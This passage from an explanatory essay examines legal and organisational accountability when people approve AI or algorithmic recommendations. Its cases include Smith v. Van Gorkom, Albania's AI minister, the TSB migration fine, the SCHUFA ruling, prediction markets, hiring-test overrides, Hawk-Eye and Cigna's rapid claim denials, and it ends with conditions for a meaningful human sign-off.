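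The directors may also have been acting defensively. Several testified that the company's lawyer had warned them they might be sued if they refused the offer. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that directors often get sued whatever they decide, and that this did not excuse them for being "stampeded into a patently unadvised act". The lawyer had apparently also told them that the law did not require a *fairness opinion*, a letter in which an investment bank states that a price is fair from a financial point of view. The court agreed, but held that this was no defence for directors who had no adequate information about the company's value from any source.

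### Whether an AI system can advise a board or sit on it

A machine can't be a director in Delaware, because section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law* requires every board member to be a natural person. Board committees must also be made up of directors. An AI system could still draft every proposal the board approves, so the rule determines who votes but not who has real authority.

The law is less clear on whether a board can rely on an AI system's advice. The same section fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

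The word "person" makes it hard for an AI system to qualify as an adviser. The legislature wrote "natural person" in the rule about directors and plain "person" in the rule about advisers, so a bank or a consultancy can count as an adviser. A language model is neither a human being nor a company. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, conclude that an AI system isn't a "person" able to exercise professional judgment or assume legal responsibility, and that a board therefore has to rely on the people who use and validate the system.

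If they are right, the law gives companies a reason to buy expensive advice that has nothing to do with its quality. Suppose a board wants an analysis of a takeover. It can get one from an AI system for €1,000, or pay a well-known consultancy €1 million for a report that the consultancy's staff prepared with the same system and then signed. Only the consultancy's report comes from a "person". The directors will also find it easier to show that they chose the adviser with reasonable care if it is well known. The extra €999,000 buys legal cover and whatever checking the consultancy's staff do. After the invented references in Deloitte's Australian report, a board can't take that checking for granted.

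A cheaper option is for the finance director to run the analysis, check it and present it under their own name, because the board can also rely on reports from officers and employees. But section 141(e) protects only members of the board and its committees, not the finance director or the head of IT who picks a payroll vendor and fears losing their job more than being sued. This option therefore lowers the directors' legal risk, but an employee will have to answer for the analysis if it was wrong.

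In the law review article *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, Thomas Uebler reads the section as encouraging directors to seek expert advice. He argues that it should protect all directors who rely on experts reasonably and in good faith, including those with a personal interest in the outcome. That reading would make a good adviser even more valuable to directors, and it shows why the definition of an adviser matters.

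AI could also raise the standard for directors. The court in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* required them to learn "all material information reasonably available to them" before deciding. Trans Union's board had about 36 hours left on Pritzker's deadline, and the judges thought it should at least have asked whether the finance department could produce a valuation in that time. An AI system can now produce a rough valuation in minutes, so a shareholder could argue that one was reasonably available and that directors who didn't ask for it were careless. If courts accept that argument, directors could be at fault for ignoring AI even though following its advice would not protect them.

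Directors also have a duty to oversee the company, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if in bad faith they fail to set up a reporting system or ignore its warnings. The lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis noted in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026) that no Delaware court had yet decided such a claim about AI risk. A 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that directors who use AI for this monitoring don't have to understand how the model works inside, but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. On this view, directors could defend themselves by showing how the company tested the system and responded to its errors.

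### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has gone further than any board. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for online services.

The legal position was more ordinary than the announcement suggested, because the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. If a bidder believes a tender was unfair, a human politician still answers for it in parliament. The opposition nevertheless called the arrangement unconstitutional.

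Rama's argument has some force, because an AI system has no relatives to favour and can't spend a bribe. But using one moves the opportunity for corruption to the people who write the specification for each tender, decide what the system may take into account, or can change the system. The state's information technology agency developed Diella, and in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors accused senior officials there of rigging tenders. The accusations don't concern Diella's decisions, but they show that bidders could have good reason to worry about the people behind a machine that awards contracts.

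Rama is also a strange person to hold responsible for thousands of purchases, because he can't examine each tender. Davies's rule is that people are accountable only for what they can change. By that rule, Rama is accountable for the decision to use the system but hardly at all for any single contract. A procurement official who awarded the same contract would be much easier to question.

### A named manager in Britain

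British financial regulators have tried to avoid that problem by naming the people responsible lower down. Since March 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks have had to record in writing which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. Each manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part follows the rules. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was responsible.

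Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the supplier of its new IT platform. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that he breached this duty by failing to make sure that TSB adequately supervised SABIS. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no contracts of its own, and considered four of them critical. On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the migration, SABIS asked those four to confirm that they were ready.

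Three companies replied within a day, and SABIS reported their confirmations in its letter of 5 April. The fourth reply came on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its right to a copy of its old platform, which was its fallback. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an update before the board's final decision on 18 April, or check whether SABIS had examined the replies critically. Parts of the new platform had already gone live and caused problems, but he had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterwards.

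Abarca had also run SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in 2015. The regulator recorded this but didn't base its findings on it. A manager who has worked for a supplier knows better than most what to ask, but may find it harder to believe that his former colleagues aren't ready.

The regulator based the fine on Abarca's income for the year before the failure, £777,356.86. It took 15% of that income to reflect the seriousness of the breach, then reduced the amount by 30% because he settled early. The fine, £81,620, was about 38 days' pay. The regulator found no dishonesty and no deliberate or reckless breach.

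The fine is small compared with what a manager can lose in other ways when a project fails. The manager in the two-vendor example stood to lose a job worth €400,000. Denis O'Connor, who writes about financial regulation, called the case a relatively rare example of action against an individual under the regime. Such a small and rare fine can hardly have much effect on its own, and the threat of being named in public probably has more.

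The regulator also wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". A contract that complied with the outsourcing rules did not protect Abarca, because the regulator expected him to actually supervise the supplier. The same reasoning should apply to a bank that buys its analysis from an AI company. The manager in charge would have to reassess the supplier after errors and ask about the companies it relies on, such as the developer of the underlying model.

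Britain has no separate AI rules for senior managers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, says its existing rules, including the senior managers regime, already cover AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to give firms practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should obtain about AI systems that could harm customers. The request shows how hard it is to know what a duty to take "reasonable steps" requires. A manager can read the Abarca decision to learn what counts as too little supervision of an IT supplier, but there is no comparable case about an AI model that gives a plausible wrong answer.

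### European rules on what counts as the decision

British regulators begin with the person in charge, whereas the European Union's highest court has begun by asking where the decision was actually made.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that it merely supplied information while its clients made the decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly.

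On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA could explain it but would have had no duty to do so.

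The court's reasoning is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The lender had formal authority because it could have ignored the score, but the court looked at real authority and found it with the company that produced the score. If a bank employee approves or refuses loans exactly as the software recommends, the employee's signature doesn't make the result a human decision under Article 22. Such automated decisions are lawful only in certain cases, for example if the applicant has explicitly consented or a contract makes them necessary. In those two cases, the applicant can demand that a human review the decision.

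However, the ruling does not cover a company's own purchases, because Article 22 protects individuals. Vendor B has no right to a human decision if an AI system marks it down, unless perhaps it is a one-person business. American lawmakers have also begun to address automated decisions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law on decisions that automated systems "materially influenced". When someone sues over such a decision under the state's discrimination law, fault is divided between the system's developer and the company that used it, according to how much each was to blame.

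Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The article mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Companies that use such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

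These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or assessing a person's credit. Choosing a payroll vendor is not one of those uses. Even where the duty applies, it requires that a person be able to overrule the machine, but a manager who expects to be punished for doing so may never try.

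New EU product liability rules will apply sooner, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. If the case is too complex for the victim to prove the defect or that it caused the injury, a court may presume what the victim cannot prove.

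A company that wasted €7 million by following an AI system's recommendation cannot claim compensation under these rules. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used purely for work are excluded. AI suppliers are therefore liable to people their products injure, but the contract between supplier and buyer determines who bears the cost of a bad purchase.

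### Care or paperwork

It is hard to test whether personal liability leads people to make better decisions, but Delaware has provided something like an experiment. A court held careless directors personally liable, and the legislature then removed most of the threat of such liability.

The price of directors' liability insurance soared after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, according to the notes in Open Casebook's teaching edition of the case. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and such clauses are now standard. According to the notes, *Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware courts imposed monetary liability on disinterested directors for a lack of care, and a court probably would not do so again on the same facts.

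Later cases support that. Williams, Koch and Lyons (2012) describe a case involving the mining company Southern Peru that ended in the largest award the Delaware Court of Chancery had ever made. The judge had already dismissed the claims against the independent directors.

Boards kept buying fairness opinions after the clauses spread, so liability was not their only reason for buying them. *Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that 80% of the companies being sold between 1994 and 2003 obtained one, as did 37% of the companies buying them. A buyer can overpay just as easily as a seller can accept too little, so the difference suggests that sellers' boards, which were the ones at risk in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, were still thinking about the courts. The charter clauses remove only damages for carelessness, and a board that looks careless can still face a lawsuit that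 delays or blocks its deal.

Davidoff argues in *Fairness Opinions* (2006) that the 1985 ruling implicitly required directors to buy a fairness opinion, even though the judges wrote that they were not requiring one. He thinks courts should drop the requirement when a market has set the price, and otherwise treat an opinion as one of several signs that directors took care.

The effects differ between buyers and sellers. Kisgen and colleagues found that opinions obtained by sellers did not affect how deals turned out. This is unsurprising. Nearly every board gets such an opinion, so having one reveals little about a particular deal. The bank that writes it also has room to reach the answer its client wants, since there are several ways to define a fair price and several ways to measure each. The managers who want the deal usually choose the bank.

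Buyers who obtained opinions paid lower premiums, and even lower premiums if several advisers gave opinions. This is the best evidence that the process improves decisions. But these buyers' share prices did 2.3% worse when they announced the deal, a difference of $23 million for a company worth $1 billion. Investors may have seen the opinion as a sign that the board had doubts. Boards probably also asked for opinions on deals that were already questionable, in which case the opinion didn't cause the worse performance.

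A fairness opinion can contain useful information even if its verdict is predictable. *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reports research comparing the valuations behind fairness opinions from 2006 to 2016 with the companies' share prices. The research found that the valuations could contain relevant information about a company's value that the share price did not. A director may therefore learn more from reading the calculations than from reading only the letter, which shows that a bank was willing to sign it.

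A SPAC is a company that raises money on the stock market to merge with a private business later. Before the merger, its public shareholders can take their money back. *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform* (2023), a law review article, finds that SPAC boards obtained fairness opinions that didn't address whether the merger was fair to those shareholders, generally from advisers with less reputation to lose. The opinions often rested on assumptions that produced implausible valuations, and the companies showed them to shareholders who were deciding whether to leave. Because they looked like the opinions that careful boards obtain, they may have misled the shareholders they were supposed to protect.

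An example with invented numbers shows why boards buy such opinions. Suppose ten directors are considering a $690 million sale, and each thinks there is a 2% chance of having to pay $1 million personally if they go ahead without an opinion. Their combined expected loss is $200,000. They wouldn't spend $1 million of their own money on an opinion just to avoid that loss, but they buy it because the company pays.

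This is the two-vendor problem again, except that the opinion has to raise the expected price by only about 0.15% to be worth $1 million to the shareholders. Even a small improvement in how the board negotiates would be enough. Williams and colleagues believe that boards have actually done a better job since *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, with more outside advisers and more elaborate procedures. Their law firm acted in several of the cases they discuss, so they are well placed to know, but they also sell the advice and so have a reason to think well of it.

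TSB produced a great deal of paperwork without asking the right question. The memorandum recommending the migration was 972 pages long. It was dated 14 April 2018, and the board considered it four days later. Reading it at two minutes a page would have taken more than 32 hours. Outside consultants had written over 40 reports on the programme. Senior executives had each signed a statement that their part of the bank was ready, and the statements were identical except for Abarca's, which had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The letter from SABIS was only in an online archive of evidence.

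Personal liability was supposed to prevent this. Each executive knew they might have to answer for the migration, and the bank responded by making everyone sign. But the regime did more than produce paperwork, because the regulator also examined what Abarca had done to check. Being the named owner of the risk may also have made him more willing to postpone the migration in 2017, though nobody can show that it did.

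In both cases, the board failed to ask a few simple questions. The judges in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* listed some that nobody had asked Trans Union's finance chief, such as why he placed $55 at the bottom of the fair range and whether the directors could see his study. If asked, he would have told the directors that he had never tried to value the company. TSB's board could have asked which tests the critical suppliers still had to finish.

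A manager can use an AI system to write a 972-page memorandum, a statement of readiness and a record of careful deliberation in an afternoon, so these documents will be weaker evidence in court that anyone thought hard. The same system could read the memorandum, the 40 reports and the suppliers' letters together and list every promise that depended on an unfinished test. Once such a check takes little effort, a regulator can reasonably ask why a manager didn't run it or, if they did, what they did about the results.

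## What managers do with better analysis and with the last word

Some companies could get cheap, accurate forecasts of their own projects long before today's AI. How their managers responded to those forecasts is some of the best field evidence on whether better analysis changes decisions.

### Forecasts that managers closed down

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract pays €1 when a product launches on time and trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group think the chance is about 30%. Companies became interested in these markets because employees often know that a project is in trouble but hesitate to tell their managers.

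*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compared prediction markets at three companies with forecasts by the companies' own experts. One of the three was Google, whose market Cowgill had helped to start. Another was Koch Industries, an American maker of basic materials, which the published version of the paper calls "Firm X".

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who traded | 1,465, from a market open to all staff | 902, from relevant departments | 57, picked by hand |
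| What they forecast | Whether the company would meet its goals | Mainly weekly car sales | Prices, the economy and politics |
| Average squared error compared with the experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

Squaring the errors gives extra weight to large ones, so Ford's 26% reduction in squared error means that the typical error was about 14% smaller. Ford's result rests on only 78 forecasts and could be luck (p = 0.104). It is still impressive, because Ford plans production around its professional forecasters' figures, while the traders were competing for a few $100 gift certificates. At Google, people who worked on a project and their friends bet too optimistically on it, but other employees bet against them.

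Google posted the prices from its internal prediction markets on its internal home page, and they could change what managers did. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders expected it to fail again. A senior manager told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

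But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers asked for a prediction market to be shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which the researchers could not name, became a famous debacle. They suggest that executives who expect to perform poorly may prefer a vague measure of their performance.

An example with invented numbers shows how that preference could arise. A project needs another €5 million and will be worth €10 million if it succeeds. The manager privately believes the chance of success is 30%, so stopping would save the company €2 million on average. The manager's job is again worth €400,000.

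| What the manager does | Chance of dismissal | Expected cost to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the project now | 20% | €80,000 |
| Carries on, and a failure looks like bad luck | 70% × 10% = 7% | €28,000 |
| Carries on after a market has published the 30% | 70% × 50% = 35% | €140,000 |

The market leads the manager to stop instead of carrying on. Stopping saves the company €2 million but costs the manager €52,000, so a manager who can close the market before it publishes a price has a financial incentive to do so.

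But the four cases are anonymous anecdotes, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz give more innocent explanations. The executives may already have known about the problems and wanted to protect morale. A forecast that a major project will fail may also be inside information, which a listed company would have to disclose or keep its staff from trading on. For that reason, Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue.

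Fear of exposure also can't explain every prediction market that closed. The economist Robin Hanson remarked that the companies in the study had discontinued their markets, according to Information Transfer Economics (2015). Google's closed in 2011 mainly because its makers had wanted to sell it to the public and could not get regulators' approval, according to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024).

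Schwarz built Google's second prediction market in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022. He tried to persuade managers to use it when forecasting how many computers Google's data centres would need, since a bad forecast could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate. But their superiors rewarded them for a process that was transparent and easy to adjust, so they had little to gain from accuracy, and adopting the market risked disrupting the work of hundreds of people. Schwarz mostly blames himself for not finding out what managers needed. He also thinks they would have welcomed forecasts about competitors, which expose nobody inside the company.

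A manager can privately ask an AI system about a project and then delete the answer, whereas everyone at Google could see the prices in its prediction markets. Managers will therefore probably be more willing to ask for AI forecasts than to accept prediction markets, but their superiors may never see the unfavorable forecasts.

### Recruiters who overruled a test

Some companies give managers the analysis and let them overrule it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged their recruiters to use the ratings but left the choice to them.

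The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. That is a large benefit when the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

To measure how often recruiters overruled the test, the researchers counted an exception for every pair in which a recruiter hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating. Suppose a recruiter has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for four jobs, and hires three greens and a red. The red was hired ahead of two greens and three yellows, which makes five exceptions. The recruiter could have made at most 22 exceptions, by hiring both reds and two yellows. The exception rate is therefore 5/22, or 23%, close to the study's average of 22%.

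Recruiters who made more exceptions to the test's results hired people who left sooner. Stays were about 6% shorter when a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation above average. The test lengthened stays by about 26% in places where the exception rate was average, but by only about 9% where it was one standard deviation higher.

The people recruiters hired as exceptions didn't stay longer than those they passed over, which suggests the recruiters hadn't seen something in interviews that the test missed. The researchers could compare the two groups because some of the people passed over were hired a month or more later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be chance. Nor did recruiters seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work, because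 exceptions didn't noticeably raise output per hour in the six companies that measured it.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. The data don't show job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned the job down would look like one who ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

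These recruiters seem to have felt free to disagree, unlike the recruiting director who told Lee and colleagues that choosing something else needs defending. They usually didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Recent research finds people similarly stubborn about AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it wrongly contradicted them. They resisted bad advice mainly because they resisted advice in general.

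The better the AI, the more often this habit leads to a wrong decision. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. If the AI is right 77% of the time, it will be right in 59% of their disagreements. If it is right 95% of the time, that rises to 89%. A manager would then need a specific reason to overrule it, such as knowing that vendor B's software has never run in a warehouse like the company's.

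Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure. A person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In their calculations, this procedure was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The calculations combined answers that people had already given, so a real workplace may not gain as much. For a purchase, a manager would write down a choice before seeing the AI's, which would also make it harder to blame the recommendation afterwards.

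### Umpires whom a camera could overrule

Unlike the recruiters, who had the last word, tennis umpires lost it in 2006, when professional tournaments began to let players challenge calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye works out where the ball landed and shows the result on a stadium screen. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024, revised November 2026), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues used Hawk-Eye's records to check umpires' original calls in 698 men's matches, 109 of them played before players could challenge.

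The umpires became more likely to call a close ball "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. A tennis ball is about 67 mm wide, so these are hard calls. The counts for all balls within 100 mm of the line show what happened overall:

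| Per 100 calls | Before challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpire called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball was in, umpire called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All wrong calls by umpires | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Wrong calls left after Hawk-Eye's corrections | 13.9 | 9.0 |

The umpires' overall accuracy improved slightly when a machine could catch their mistakes, though after the researchers adjusted for differences between matches, the improvement could be chance. So they didn't get lazy, but the kind of mistake they made changed.

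The likely reason is that correcting a wrong "out" call causes more trouble than correcting a wrong "in" call. If an umpire calls a ball "in" and the camera shows it was out, the point is normally over. If the umpire wrongly calls it "out", play has already stopped, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which players can dispute in front of the crowd.

Fear of being overruled can't fully explain how the umpires changed. Hawk-Eye overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so umpires who simply wanted to avoid public correction should have called more balls out. They called more balls in instead, because being corrected on a wrong "in" call caused less trouble. Within matches, umpires adjusted after both kinds of correction, but more strongly after a wrong "out" call.

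Almog and colleagues can't separate embarrassment from other motives, such as a wish to keep the match moving. Their comparison also depends on only seven tournaments without challenges. In the tournaments they observed both before and after the change, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. They cite two 2026 studies of baseball, which introduced a similar challenge system that year. In one, pressure from challenges also shifted umpires' decisions.

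The finding suggests that a company should consider which purchasing mistakes its reviews expose. In the two-vendor example, everyone notices when a project fails, but nobody notices when a manager pays A €3 million for €1 million worth of reliability. An AI system could check every purchase afterwards and report overpayments as well as failures. That might push managers towards B, but only if their superiors questioned them about overpayments too, instead of just filing the report.

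Recommendations can affect people in a similar way before they decide. Almog and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alex Albright in which recommendations of leniency changed American judges' bail decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stayed the same. The result is consistent with judges using the recommendation as cover in case a released defendant commits a crime. Pressure can also discourage people from using advice. In an experiment that Almog ran in 2025, workers used AI less, and did worse, when the person evaluating them could see that they relied on it.

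### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

Some people keep the last word but hardly use it. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions that Cigna thinks justify it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal.

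In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, and 50 claims took about ten seconds.

One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours' work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about five years.

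The system saved money because it was fast. Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and a doctor process a refusal in the normal way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A proper review would have cost more than that, so without the quick signature Cigna would have done better to pay the claims.

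Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, according to one of its documents. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor refused the claim because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

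Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also pointed out that patients had already had the treatment, so the reviews affected only who paid. The system's designer, Alan Muney, argued that it refused only claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that having doctors check each one would add to the cost of medicine. That is a reasonable argument for letting the software decide openly, but a poor one for putting a doctor's name on the letters sent to patients.

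Patients sued Cigna, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included breach of *fiduciary duty*, the duty to act in the interests of the people whose benefits one manages, and that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the patients amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A ruling at this stage decides only whether the accusations would amount to a case if they were true. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the law and that PXDX is an "algorithm".

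A similar lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used by the insurer UnitedHealth. By September 2026, the suit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

Lawmakers have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. But many states already required insurers' doctors to review such refusals when Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches, so specifying who decides is not enough. An Arizona law passed in 2025 addresses this more directly by requiring a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical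 judgement. However, it sets no minimum review time, and a regulator would need records like Cigna's to tell a brief review from none.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish argued that the blame a person absorbs in a moral crumple zone protects the automated system and the company behind it. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on them, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height.

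A person becomes a crumple zone when they have little control but other people think they had a lot. Lee and colleagues found that workers had little control in some of the workplaces they studied. They sort workplace AI into three roles. An "assistant" advises a worker who decides, an "arbiter" decides and leaves the worker to explain the decision, and a "manager" directs the work or makes recommendations that everyone expects the worker to follow. In the last two roles, workers can remain answerable for outcomes they no longer control.

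Cigna's doctors fit the description only partly. ProPublica published some of their names, but the patients sued the company. Patients who paid their bills without appealing bore most of the cost, so the arrangement worked more like one of Davies's accountability sinks. Carlos Abarca doesn't fit the description, because he could have asked TSB's supplier for an update before the migration, and the regulator fined him for not doing so.

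When a manager signs for a purchase that an AI system prepared and misses a flaw, blame is fair if the manager could have found the flaw by asking an obvious question, and it may make the next manager more careful. If the flaw was in data that the manager couldn't see, other managers learn from the blame only to avoid signing.

### What makes a sign-off real

A signature is a decision only if the person could reasonably have refused, which takes four things.

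*Time* is the easiest to measure, and companies often set it without realising. Suppose AI agents ask one manager to approve 300 actions a day. At two minutes each, that is ten hours' work. A manager with only an hour a day for it has 12 seconds per request. Lee and colleagues cite a classification of AI agent users as operators, collaborators, consultants, approvers or observers. This manager is officially an approver but in practice an observer. The company could require approval only for, say, the ten actions a day that are hardest to undo, which would give the manager six minutes for each.

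*Information* means something the machine's recommendation doesn't already contain. Cigna's doctors didn't open the patient's file, so more time by itself would not have helped them. A manager who reads only the AI system's summary of two bids is in the same position. Reading one of the bids or calling one of B's customers could show the manager that the summary was wrong.

The power to refuse has to include a workable alternative. A manager who can reject a recommendation only by cancelling the project will hardly ever reject one. TSB kept a copy of its old platform as a fallback until shortly before the migration. Once it gave up its right to the copy, refusing to migrate became much harder.

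The last condition is that *refusing is no harder or riskier than agreeing*. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled, which gave them a reason to hurry. In the earlier warehouse example, a manager who expected harsher treatment for overriding the AI system followed advice that cost the company €3 million. Superiors can reduce this pressure by asking the same questions about every failed purchase, whether or not the manager followed the advice.

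Recruiters in the hiring study seem to have had all four conditions, yet many made worse choices than they would have by following the test. A decision that meets the conditions is real but can still be bad. If a company removes every penalty for refusing, it also protects managers who refuse out of bias or overconfidence.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the discretion of people who make many exceptions, giving recruiters more feedback on how their hires turn out, or tying pay more closely to results. They also cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel, who showed that under some conditions a company does best to cap the number of exceptions. A recruiter with a cap can still make exceptions, but has to save them for the cases that matter most. Hoffman and colleagues warn that such limits could demoralise managers or waste the knowledge some of them have, and that their result may not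 apply to more complex jobs.

A cap on exceptions suits decisions that people make often enough for a company to count the results. A recruiter who hires 200 people leaves a record the company can use to check whether the exceptions did better or worse than the rest. A head of IT who buys one payroll system in ten years leaves no such record, so superiors can only judge the reasons for the choice.

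Companies can also test whether approvers are paying attention by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones. Someone who would catch half of them has only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so five are enough to identify most people who approve without checking. A single large purchase doesn't provide a series of recommendations to test. Instead, before the AI system reports, superiors could ask the manager to write down what finding would make the manager refuse its recommendation. A manager who can't name one isn't ready to approve it.
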